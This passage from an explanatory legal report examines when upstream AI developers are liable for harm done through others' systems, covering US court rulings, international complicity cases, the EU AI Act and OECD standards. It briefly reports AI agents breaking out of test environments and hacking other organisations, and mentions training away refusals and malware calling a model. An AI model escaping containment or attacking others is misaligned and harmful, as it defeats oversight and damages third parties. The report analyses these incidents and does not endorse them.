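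This reasoning protects a developer that sells through a cloud reseller and doesn't know which firms build on its model. It would protect Anthropic less in a case about Maven. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon and negotiated special terms for military use, so it could hardly claim not to know its customer. A claimant would still have to show that Anthropic knew about a particular wrong, even though the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

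The ruling also gives suppliers a reason not to learn who their customers' customers are. Export officials can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and patent law has a similar rule. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026), a law professor's guest post on Goldman's blog, explains that the Supreme Court held in 2011 that *wilful blindness* can take the place of knowledge. A company is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately acts to avoid confirming it. Recklessness is not enough. If courts applied the same test to a model developer, selling through Amazon for ordinary commercial reasons would not meet it. The developer might meet it, though, if it told Amazon to remove customers' names from its reports after learning that one of them was probably a criminal group.

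Justice Jackson wrote separately to stress that the gun statute was meant to leave gun regulation to legislatures. AI developers have no comparable federal immunity, so people harmed through a general-purpose model can sue for negligence without having to show that the developer was an accomplice. A negligence claim may succeed based on what the developer should have known.

### Copyright has its own rule

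In March 2026 the Court decided a case in which the supplier, Cox, had received far more specific warnings. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. A firm working for Sony and other music companies traced illegal copying to particular connections and sent Cox 163,148 notices in roughly two years. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it closed only 32 accounts for infringement while closing hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

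The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) agree that Cox was not liable, but they give different reasons. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways:

1. The provider *induced* infringement, by actively encouraging it through specific acts. In *Grokster* (2005), for example, two companies marketed their file-sharing software as a way to copy protected music.
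2. The provider sold a service *tailored to infringement*, meaning one that has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had done neither. It discouraged infringement, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes. Continuing to serve a customer it knew would infringe was not enough to make it liable.

"Tailored" has an unusually narrow meaning here, because a product adapted to one customer in every detail doesn't count as tailored if it still has plenty of lawful uses. The Court took this test from its 1984 decision on Sony's Betamax video recorder, which people could use to copy films illegally or to watch a programme later. Ochoa notes that the children's television presenter Fred Rogers helped Sony's case by testifying that he was happy for families to record his show. A general-purpose model passes the test as easily as the Betamax did, but a version trained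 only to reproduce one singer's recordings might not.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting available in copyright cases. Under the majority's rule, she pointed out, a provider may sell a connection to a company it knows runs a website containing only pirated material. In her view, knowledge can sometimes prove intent, so someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may be liable for aiding the shooting even without wanting anyone to be shot.

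Sotomayor still ruled for Cox because its knowledge was not specific enough. A notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who might be a teenager in the house or a neighbour with the password. Some of Cox's customers were regional internet companies with thousands of users, and she compared them to the distributors in the gun case.

An AI developer that provides direct hosted access to its model often has better information than Cox did. An account usually belongs to one business, so a notice that identifies the account also identifies the organisation responsible for it. If that organisation is an integrator with 50 client agencies, the developer, like Cox, may not know which of them is breaking the law.

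The majority's rule governs copyright. It would help a developer sued because customers used its model to copy songs, but would not settle whether the developer itself infringed copyright when it trained the model. The decision also did not change the general law on aiding and abetting, so a claim about discrimination or surveillance would not have to meet the two-part test. Lawyers will still try to extend the test to other areas of law. Ochoa expects defendants in trademark cases to rely on it, and notes that it replaced a standard appeals courts had used for over 50 years, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability.

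### Why the claim against Google went forward

One American claim of this kind against an AI company survived a motion to dismiss. In May 2025, in the case over Sewell Setzer's death, Judge Conway allowed Megan Garcia to argue both that Google had aided Character Technologies and that it had supplied a component. The wrong Google allegedly aided was distributing a defective product to the public.

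Conway thought it plausible to infer that Google actually knew the later app was defective, because its employees had warned in 2021 about users reading too much into a chatbot's words. She pointed to Google's cloud services as the help it gave. She distinguished them from Twitter's services, which were open to everybody, because Google's were available only to "highly sophisticated parties" and "were catered to fit Character Technologies' specific needs".

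Goldman objects that the judge could not yet consider what Google or Character Technologies had done about the problem after 2021. This gap is serious because an employee's concern about an unreleased model is evidence that Google understood a type of risk, but it doesn't show that Google knew, two years later, that another company's app had the same fault.

The reasoning about customised services is also weak, because adapting a service does not by itself prove that the supplier was helping with the wrongful part of the customer's business. If any customisation were enough, nearly every large cloud contract would qualify. Direct Sales adapted its terms to the doctor's illegal trade by giving its best discounts on orders that no honest doctor would place, whereas Google's alleged adaptations could have served any fast-growing software company.

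Conway ruled two weeks before the Supreme Court decided the gun case, so she could not take it into account. No higher court reviewed her reasoning because of the settlement. A later judge could accept her distinction between mass-market and customised services but require a closer link between the customisation and the harm.

### Knowledge or purpose in international crimes

International criminal law covers genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The international courts that try these crimes mostly try individuals rather than companies, so the accused would be the developer's chief executive or an engineer, who could go to prison if convicted. Some national courts can also prosecute the company.

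The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone applied what they took to be customary law. Under their test, an accomplice is someone who gives practical help, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on the crime, and who knows that this assists the crime. The accomplice does not have to want the crime to happen, so an arms dealer who sells only for profit can be guilty.

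The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has stricter wording. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. In a 2016 case about bribed witnesses, the court's trial judges held that merely knowing the help will assist the offence is not enough to make someone an accomplice. A developer who regrets what a customer does with a model but keeps supplying it for the money would have a strong defence under this provision.

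The next paragraph of the same article weakens that defence by covering people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, if they know the group intends to commit it. An executive who knew that a militia was using a model to choose which villagers to kill might not meet the purpose requirement but still be covered by this provision. The ICC can usually act only if the crime took place in a member state or the accused is a citizen of one, and neither the US nor Iran is a member.

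International judges have also disagreed about how closely the help must relate to the crime. Momčilo Perišić, who headed the Yugoslav army's general staff, sent officers, fuel and ammunition to the Bosnian Serb army. A trial court sentenced him to 27 years for aiding that army's crimes in Sarajevo and Srebrenica. In February 2013, appeals judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted him because the prosecution had not proved that his help was *specifically directed* at the crimes. The Bosnian Serb army was also fighting an ordinary war, and his supplies could have been meant for that.

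Seven months later, the appeals judges of the Sierra Leone court refused to follow this decision. They found that customary law does not require specific direction, and they upheld the conviction and 50-year sentence of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had supplied arms and men to rebels in Sierra Leone. Terrorising civilians was central to how the rebels fought, so supporting their military operations also helped them commit crimes.

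In January 2014 a different panel of appeals judges at the Yugoslav tribunal rejected the *Perišić* approach outright in the case of the politician Nikola Šainović. The prosecutor then asked the tribunal to reconsider Perišić's acquittal, but it refused. In 2015 its appeals judges overturned the acquittals of two Serbian security officials because the trial judges had required specific direction. *Perišić* is therefore the outlier, although another court could still find it persuasive.

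The dispute over specific direction matters most for general-purpose tools. A developer's model might do the office work of an army that also commits massacres. If the law requires specific direction, the developer can point to the payroll and the fuel orders and will probably win. Under *Taylor* and *Šainović*, that lawful work is not a defence in itself. The judges would examine whether the model had a substantial effect on the massacres and whether the developer knew it. A model that only calculated soldiers' wages probably would not have had a substantial effect, but one that sorted captured identity cards by religion might have.

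### The man who sold thiodiglycol

The case of Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, is one of the closest precedents for a supplier of ordinary goods. He sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol between 1984 and 1988. Saddam Hussein's government made mustard gas from it and used the gas in Iran and against Kurds in Iraq. In December 2005 a court in The Hague sentenced him to 15 years for complicity in war crimes. An appeals court raised this to 17 years in 2007. In 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction but cut the sentence by six months because the proceedings had taken so long.

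No document recorded an order for mustard gas, so the courts inferred van Anraat's knowledge from several circumstances that supported one another. He traded in chemicals and knew what this one could be used to make. The quantities were hard to explain by the needs of Iraq's civilian industry. Iraq was at war, and its use of chemical weapons was public knowledge for most of the period. He had also sent shipments by roundabout routes with papers that hid their destination, which an honest seller to a textile factory would have had no reason to do.

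Dutch law made the prosecution somewhat easier because it treats consciously accepting a considerable chance of a result as a form of intent. Even so, the courts acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew of any plan to destroy the Kurds as a group. A supplier can therefore be an accomplice to one crime and not to another, even when both charges are based on the same attacks.

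In 1946 a British military court tried three men from a firm that had supplied Zyklon B, a pesticide, to Auschwitz. It sentenced the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy to death, and acquitted a technician who had no influence over the sales. By that reasoning, an engineer who maintains a model would usually face less legal risk than the executive who approves the contract, even if the engineer understands the system better.

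High volume is weaker evidence against the developer of a language model than against a seller of morphine or of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor. A country's ink and textile industries can use only so much thiodiglycol, but legitimate uses of text have no such limit. An army that sends ten times more requests than expected may be planning massacres, or it may have started using the model for accounting. A prosecutor would therefore need more evidence about what the model was used for.

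### What *Cisco v. Doe* decided

For a long time, people who accused American companies of aiding abuses abroad tried to use this international law in American courts. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended most of those attempts when it ruled in a suit against the network company Cisco and two of its executives. The claimants were followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999.

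The alleged help went well beyond selling standard equipment. According to the complaint, as summarized by the dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), China wanted a national surveillance system called the Golden Shield, but its own engineers could not build it. Cisco actively sought the work, and its Chinese marketing material promised to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong. Internal files described followers as "viruses". Engineers in California then designed a system that identified individual followers from their online activity, and later supported, upgraded and expanded it. The claimants said that officials used its data to find people and force them to renounce their beliefs under torture. No court has ruled on whether any of this is true, because Cisco asked for the case to be dismissed before trial.

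One of the two statutes the claimants relied on, the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners over violations of international law, but it does not spell out what they can sue for. In 2004 the Supreme Court said that judges could, with great caution, recognise a few new kinds of claim. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, held that judges may no longer do so. She reasoned that creating a right to sue is a task for Congress, and that such cases always risk interfering with foreign policy. The ruling does not affect three kinds of claim that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century, which concern piracy, ambassadors and promises of safe passage.

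The other statute, the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, does create a right to sue a person who "subjects" someone to torture under the authority of a foreign state. One claimant had sued the two executives under it. The Court held that the Act does not cover people who only aid a torturer. Eight justices agreed with that result and Justice Sotomayor disagreed, according to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026).

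The Court did not decide whether Cisco's alleged conduct was complicity in torture. Barrett wrote that there is "necessarily no liability" for aiding violations for which courts cannot create a right to sue, but she was addressing who may bring a civil claim under the 1789 statute. The ruling does not mean that building a surveillance system for a repressive government is lawful, and it does not change what counts as aiding a crime in The Hague. Cisco did not dispute before the Supreme Court that international law recognises liability for aiding these abuses.

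Sotomayor's dissent, most of which Justices Kagan and Jackson joined, accused the majority of overruling the 2004 decision without admitting it. She argued that judges could weigh foreign policy case by case. In this case, Congress and the executive had both repeatedly condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China had not objected to the lawsuit. She also rejected the fear of endless litigation, citing a count of only 300 suits under the statute up to 2022, 52 of which succeeded. She wrote that a company that sets up a torture chamber with all the necessary tools has subjected people to torture, no matter who uses the tools.

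Sotomayor was persuasive on the practical point, since a single case against an American company over work done in California would not necessarily have disrupted relations with China. The majority had a better argument on the 1991 Act. People don't normally say that a company "subjects" a person to torture by selling software to the torturer's employer, and Kagan and Jackson joined Sotomayor on the older statute but not on this one.

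White & Case expects fewer settlements too, because claimants have lost much of their bargaining power. Victims can still try state law, foreign courts or the remaining federal statutes, such as the one used in *Taamneh*. The 1991 Act would never have let families in Minab sue over an American strike, because it covers only abuses committed under the authority of a foreign state.

### What evidence would count against a model developer

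Suppose the agency in the discriminatory version of the benefits case gets the model through direct hosted access. The claimants would need evidence that the developer knew about the minister's order, and different evidence that it helped the agency carry the order out.

| Evidence | What it adds on knowledge | What it adds on help |
|---|---|---|
| News reports that some agencies misuse AI | Little, since the gun makers knew as much about some dealers | Nothing |
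| A documented notice naming the agency, the account and the practice | A great deal | Nothing by itself |
| Custom training on the agency's files | A great deal, if the files or instructions reveal the aim | A great deal, if the training serves the discriminatory task |
| The developer's engineers working at the agency | Whatever they see and hear there | Depends on what they build |
| Ordinary service after a specific notice | Makes ignorance hard to claim | Often too passive for an American civil claim |
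| A discount or extra capacity after a specific notice | The same | Much more, as with the morphine sales |

The quality of a warning matters more than the number of warnings. Cox received 163,148 notices and still did not know who was copying the music. One letter from a legal aid charity, naming the account and enclosing a leaked copy of the minister's order, would give a developer more information than all of those notices. An anonymous message saying that the agency is racist would be much less informative, though it might be a good reason to investigate.

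For custom training, the purpose of the change matters. Suppose the agency asks for a version that reads bad scans more accurately. That helps the discriminatory scheme run smoothly, but it would help any honest agency too. If the agency instead asks for a version that guesses ethnicity from surnames and marks those files for investigation, the developer is working on the wrongful part of the system. Judge Conway's phrase about services fitted to a customer's "specific needs" is too imprecise to distinguish the two versions, since it would cover both. A court should also examine the version the developer actually supplied, because the base model's ability to write poetry does not give the surname classifier a lawful use.

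Engineers who work at a customer's offices can learn things that no prompt contains, such as the targets posted on the wall and what staff call the claimants. American law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so a developer could not easily argue that it didn't know because the engineers never told headquarters. Technical advice alone does not make a supplier responsible for the finished product under the law on component parts, but in an aiding-and-abetting case, the engineers' visit could be the best evidence of what the supplier knew.

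Courts are most likely to disagree about a developer that receives a credible notice and carries on. *Taamneh* and the gun case suggest that continuing a standard service is usually too passive, unless some other law requires the supplier to act. Under Sotomayor's approach in *Cox*, a court could find that a developer intended a specific wrong if it was practically certain of that wrong and kept supplying the means for it. If the wrong were an international crime, judges following *Taylor* would need to find only knowledge and a substantial effect, not intent. A developer that hosts its model also has less claim to be passive than a gun maker, because its own computers process each new request. For the developer of an open-weight model, responsibility depends mainly on what it knew before release and on any help it gave afterwards.

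These rules give a developer less reason to fear asking questions than its lawyers may suppose. Under the *Halberstam* test, a supplier is liable for aiding and abetting only if it knew of its role when it gave the help. If the developer questions the agency in March and discovers the minister's order, it does not become an accomplice to the suspensions in February. Its risk of liability begins with the 20,000 files that arrive in April, which it can refuse to process.

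## What do AI laws and human rights standards ask of the upstream developer?

AI laws and human rights standards create duties before there is an identifiable victim, whereas a court hearing an aiding-and-abetting claim looks back at what a supplier knew when it gave its help. The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed of these laws, requires developers to inform the firms that build on their models, but it requires almost none of those firms to tell the developer what they have built. Under the UN and OECD standards on business conduct, by contrast, a company should find out how customers use its products and act on what it learns, but these standards are voluntary.

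### How the AI Act divides the work

Under the Act, the upstream developer is the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, and the integrator is the provider of an AI system. By the rough test in the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, images or video.

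The strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which the Act defines largely by their task. Deciding who receives public benefits is one such task, so the benefits agency's system would be high-risk.

| Who | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for integrators, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | August 2025 |
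| Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | The same, plus evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | August 2025 |
| Integrator of a high-risk system | Risk management, testing, design for human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Operator of a high-risk system | Competent human oversight, suitable input data, monitoring, logs kept for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |

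The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed most of them through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules start later for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. In June, the Commission was still writing its guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Draft guidelines on classification would cover linked AI systems whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*. An integrator might therefore gain little by splitting the benefits pipeline into several agents that each look harmless.

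For another year, the Act will impose duties on the developer, but its high-risk provisions will impose none on the firm that wrote the scoring rules or the agency that allowed two days for 400 files.

### What the developer must tell integrators

The European Commission's *Article 53* page describes two sets of documents. The developer must keep one set, including its evaluation results, for authorities that ask for it. It must make the other available to integrators. This second set must give them a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. An annex lists the second set's minimum contents, such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its maximum input length and the origin of its training data.

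The article mentions evaluation results only in the set of information for authorities. A developer could arguably satisfy the rule on integrators by warning that its model may leave things out of long documents. But the firm that built the benefits system would need something more precise, such as the error rate for bad scans.

One of the July amendments may help. The new text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page requires anyone who supplies an AI model for a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the system's provider, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. An integrator could ask for error rates by type of document, though a small software firm will have little bargaining power against a developer with thousands of customers. The duty also takes effect only when the other high-risk rules do.

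Some developers also sell finished systems, such as chatbots, and a customer may put one to a high-risk use. The customer then takes over the provider's duties for that system, and the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt from these requirements if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. A developer can therefore avoid them by banning high-risk uses in its terms, whether or not it enforces the ban.

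### The most capable models, open models and armies

The Act presumes that a model has *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, systemic risk comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The developer must assess and reduce such risks, including those that stem from "the use" of its model (as quoted by Mishcon de Reya). Its assessment must therefore cover systems that others build, but only if the danger is large enough to matter across the EU. One agency's wrongful suspensions would not qualify, but a tendency to drop letters might if hundreds of agencies relied on the same model.

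Developers of free and open-source models need not prepare either set of documents, but they must still provide a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Developers also lose it if they make money from the model, for example by charging for commercial use, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The new rule on written agreements is hard to reconcile with this exemption, because the rule's own open-source exemption excludes general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule requires a developer to make an agreement with every high-risk integrator that downloads its model, including those it has never heard of.

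The Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The preamble, as reproduced by DATUREX, applies this exclusion even to systems first sold for civilian use. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, national security is difficult to separate from ordinary public security, which is not excluded.

The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies this exclusion to "AI systems", while the exclusion for scientific research covers "AI systems or AI models". Maven would therefore fall outside the Act, but Anthropic would keep its duties for a Claude model it also sells to European businesses. Those duties would do little to protect people an army targets, because nobody in the excluded part of the chain has to follow the Act's rules on testing and oversight.

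### When changing a model makes someone its provider

Many integrators fine-tune a model before they use it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats fine-tuners as a separate group of actors, but the Act has no special role for them. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, this applies when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

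Engineers commonly estimate training compute as

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes. Suppose a developer trained a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

A modifier would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵. The benefits integrator fine-tunes the model on a year of case files, which is 240,000 files of about 5,000 tokens each, or 1.2 billion tokens:

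6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.2 × 10⁹) = 3.6 × 10²¹ operations

This is 0.018% of the threshold. The integrator would need more than 5,500 years of case files to become the model's provider.

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that fallback thresholds apply if a modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In this example that is a sixth of the real threshold, so a developer's secrecy about its training can make a customer more likely to count as a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, even then the customer has duties only for its own modification.

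Compute is a poor measure of the changes that matter most here. A firm can train away a model's refusals, or teach it to guess ethnicity from surnames, with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a firm as a provider, but its FAQ describes the high threshold as a way to spare most fine-tuners that status.

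The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out. If the developer itself makes a version for one customer that refuses fewer requests, it is still that version's provider, however small the change.

A company can become the provider of a high-risk *system* without training a model, by putting its name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifying such a system, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An agency that bought a general office assistant and instructed it to judge benefit claims would take on all the duties of an integrator. An integrator can also take on the duties attached to the model if the upstream developer has expressly excluded the EU market and the integrator sells there anyway, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory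 guidelines*.

### Who has to report back

Once the high-risk rules apply, the European Commission's *Article 26* will require an operator that identifies a serious incident to inform the system's provider immediately, and then the authorities. The provider will have its own duty to report serious incidents to national authorities, but neither the operator nor the provider will have to inform the model's developer.

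Under the Act, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident. If the benefits agency discovered that its software discriminated against a minority, it would have to notify the integrator and a national regulator, but the developer might not hear about it from any of them.

The developer of a systemic-risk model must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. A draft on incident reporting (European Commission, 2025) treats this as a separate duty and does not explain how to carry it out. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to tell integrators and users how to report incidents, but nobody has to use the channel, so a developer that wants reliable reports has to require them in its contracts.

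The Act gives integrators one way to send information upstream, but it goes to the regulator rather than the developer. Through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), integrators can allege that a model's developer has broken the rules. The developer has no matching right to be told about faults in an integrator's system. There are reasons to limit such a right, since an incident report may contain claimants' private letters or an integrator's trade secrets. A short notice naming the task, the fault and the number of people affected would avoid most of that problem. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) adds that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's list of roles, which makes it harder to know whom to notify.

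### The first enforcement cases

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with sales of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. Over the summer, AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

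Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they were running laboratory tests, but an agent that breaks into another firm's servers is plainly operating outside the laboratory. Whatever the Commission decides, these cases will not establish what a developer owes when an integrator's product causes harm, because they concern what developers did with their own models.

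### Catastrophes under American state law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on *frontier* developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires such reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law also starts in 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

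These laws cover some harm done through other people's systems. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available for others to use, modify or combine with other software. But the law addresses *catastrophic risk*, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

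The benefits system could therefore ruin thousands of people without coming close to meeting the definition. The strike on Minab killed enough people to reach the threshold, but an officer reportedly approved the target, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so it gives injured people no claim of their own. Members of the public can report a critical incident to the state, but integrators have no duty to report one.

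### Causing, contributing and being linked

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to every company and cover harm to any internationally recognised human right, not only catastrophes. They sort a company's involvement in harm into three categories, which determine how the company should respond.

| Involvement | In the discriminatory benefits case | Expected response |
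|---|---|---|
| The company *causes* the harm | A private contractor that ran the scheme and stopped the payments itself | Stop, and put the harm right |
| The company *contributes* to it | An integrator that designed a score based on surnames | Stop contributing, help put right its share, and press the others to stop |
| The harm is *directly linked* to its products by a business relationship | A developer that sold ordinary access to its model | Press the wrongdoer to prevent or reduce the harm |

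*Leverage* is the pressure a company can put on others. Business relationships include those with government bodies, so sales to armies and benefits agencies count. In 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights applied the principles to states and companies that buy and deploy AI.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses the same three categories in its guidelines for multinational companies. Under its new AI guidance (OECD, 2026), a company contributes to harm if its activities cause harm in combination with those of others, or if they "cause, facilitate or incentivise another entity" to do harm. The contribution must be substantial, which excludes minor or trivial ones. OECD guidance from 2018 also considers whether the company encouraged the harm, whether it could or should have known about it, and whether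 it did anything to reduce the risk.

In one of the OECD's examples, a company sells software that reads workers' emails and flags negative remarks about their employer. It supplies the software to a firm known to have been fined for union busting, which uses it to dismiss organisers. The seller has contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to do harm, the design lacked safeguards and the customer's record made abuse more likely. If the seller instead provides the software to a university for a study, and the university uses it to secretly monitor its own staff, the seller has not contributed to the harm.

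The seller in this example is more like an integrator than an upstream developer, since it designed the whole product for monitoring. The other examples concern a company that leaks its own users' data and a company that buys training data. None of the examples covers a general-purpose model inside a customer's harmful system, so applying the test to that case means extending it.

### Before and after a warning

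Suppose the developer sells standard hosted access to an integrator that serves 50 agencies. One agency follows a minister's order to target an ethnic minority, and nobody tells the developer. The developer is probably directly linked to the harm. It has no duty under these standards to compensate the claimants, but it should already have been looking for this kind of problem.

Because a general-purpose system may be linked to harm through thousands of relationships, the OECD recommends that developers start where harm is most likely and most severe. It does not expect them to investigate every customer. A short questionnaire could flag high-risk sales for a closer look. The OECD also suggests that companies train their sales staff on end uses and set up a way for sales partners to pass on information about risks. A developer that set this up with a cloud reseller would receive some of the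 reports that the AI Act does not require.

If the developer skipped all this and sold to an agency with a public record of discrimination, it might be contributing to the harm even before any letter arrived. Ignorance is a weaker excuse here than in an American aiding-and-abetting case, because the OECD standard covers what the company should have known. A developer that trained a version of its model to guess ethnicity from surnames for the agency would be contributing from the start.

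Suppose a legal aid charity now sends the developer the minister's order and the name of the account. The warning changes what response is reasonable, though it does not by itself turn the developer's link to the harm into a contribution. The developer could ask the integrator for an explanation, demand that it stop serving this agency, and make contract renewal depend on the answer. If that failed, the developer could suspend the account.

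Suspension would also affect the other 49 agencies, some of which may use the software to pay people faster. The OECD treats ending a relationship as a last resort, unless the harm is very severe or there is no realistic way to reduce it, and asks companies to consider who else would suffer. If the integrator can separate one agency's use from the rest, cutting off only that use is therefore better than cutting off the integrator.

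If the developer ignores the letter and keeps processing 20,000 files a month, its position gets worse. According to the OECD, a direct link can become a contribution over time if the company takes no steps to reduce the risk. The OECD's example is a company that keeps buying data from a supplier that mistreats its workers, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a seller whose own computers run part of the harmful system. Once its link became a contribution, the developer would be expected to help remedy the harm to claimants. In *Taamneh* and *Cox*, by contrast, the Supreme Court treated continued ordinary service as too passive for liability.

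On a closed network, the developer still has some leverage because it can withhold updates and support or refuse to renew the contract. With an open-weight model, it has to act mostly before the weights are public, for example by giving access in stages. Under the standards, a developer should ask the kind of question that the Pentagon counted against Anthropic, however it supplies the model.

### Whether voluntary standards change anything

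Critics object that companies can ignore these standards without consequence. The OECD calls its standards voluntary and separate from legal liability. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, also complains in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the guidance fails to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment, though it considers the guidance useful.

Governments that follow the OECD guidelines run offices called *National Contact Points*, which hear complaints about companies, offer mediation and publish their conclusions, but cannot order a company to pay. In 2015 the British office criticised Gamma International, which sold surveillance software, for lacking proper human rights checks on its customers. It could not confirm the complainants' central allegation, that Gamma had supplied Bahrain. A complaint about an AI developer could easily end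 the same way, because a contact point can't force a company to open its customer files.

Defenders reply that voluntary standards often become legal ones. The OECD notes that legislators increasingly build its due diligence steps into binding rules. Judges can also use the standards to decide how much care the law requires, as a Dutch court did with the UN principles in a 2021 climate case against Shell. Governments and large customers can write the standards into contracts, which makes them enforceable between the parties.

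The record so far only partly supports this reply. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive is the most prominent law of this kind, but lawmakers have narrowed it to very large companies and delayed it until 2029. It also deals mainly with a company's suppliers. After a sale, it covers only distribution, transport and storage, so it would not require a developer to examine how a benefits agency uses its model.

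## Which developers should have to review which uses?

Most binding rules apply to an upstream developer only after someone has been harmed, while the standards that call for anticipating harm are voluntary. A limited duty to review uses is practical, though a duty to review every use would be unworkable. The limited duty would depend on how much harm a use could do and how closely the developer works with the customer, and it would increase once the developer received a credible warning.

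### Four cases under the same tests

Four kinds of supply show where the existing tests disagree.

- A developer supplies its model for a targeting platform under a contract, as Anthropic did for Maven.
- A developer's engineers help another firm build a consumer app. Megan Garcia alleged something similar about Google and Character.AI.
- Malicious software calls a hosted model from an ordinary account, as PROMPTFLUX called Gemini.
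- A surveillance tool runs on downloaded weights, as one apparently did on Llama.

The table is based on the assumption that each system did harm and that the model contributed to it. Nobody has established this for Maven or Character.AI, and PROMPTFLUX was still an experiment.

| Case | Weapons review | Component liability | Aiding and abetting | Human rights test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting platform under contract | The state may have to review it; the developer does not | Unlikely, and American courts may reject any claim over combat | Only if the developer knew it was helping with a crime, not a mistake | Directly linked; contributing if it should have seen the danger and did nothing |
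| Consumer app built with the developer's help | None | Likely in the US if the help shaped an unsafe design | Weak, unless the developer knew of the app's fault | Probably contributing |
| Malicious software calling a hosted model | None for the developer; a state may have to review its own hacking tools | Unlikely, unless the model should have refused | Unlikely before a specific warning, arguable after one | Directly linked; the developer should close the account |
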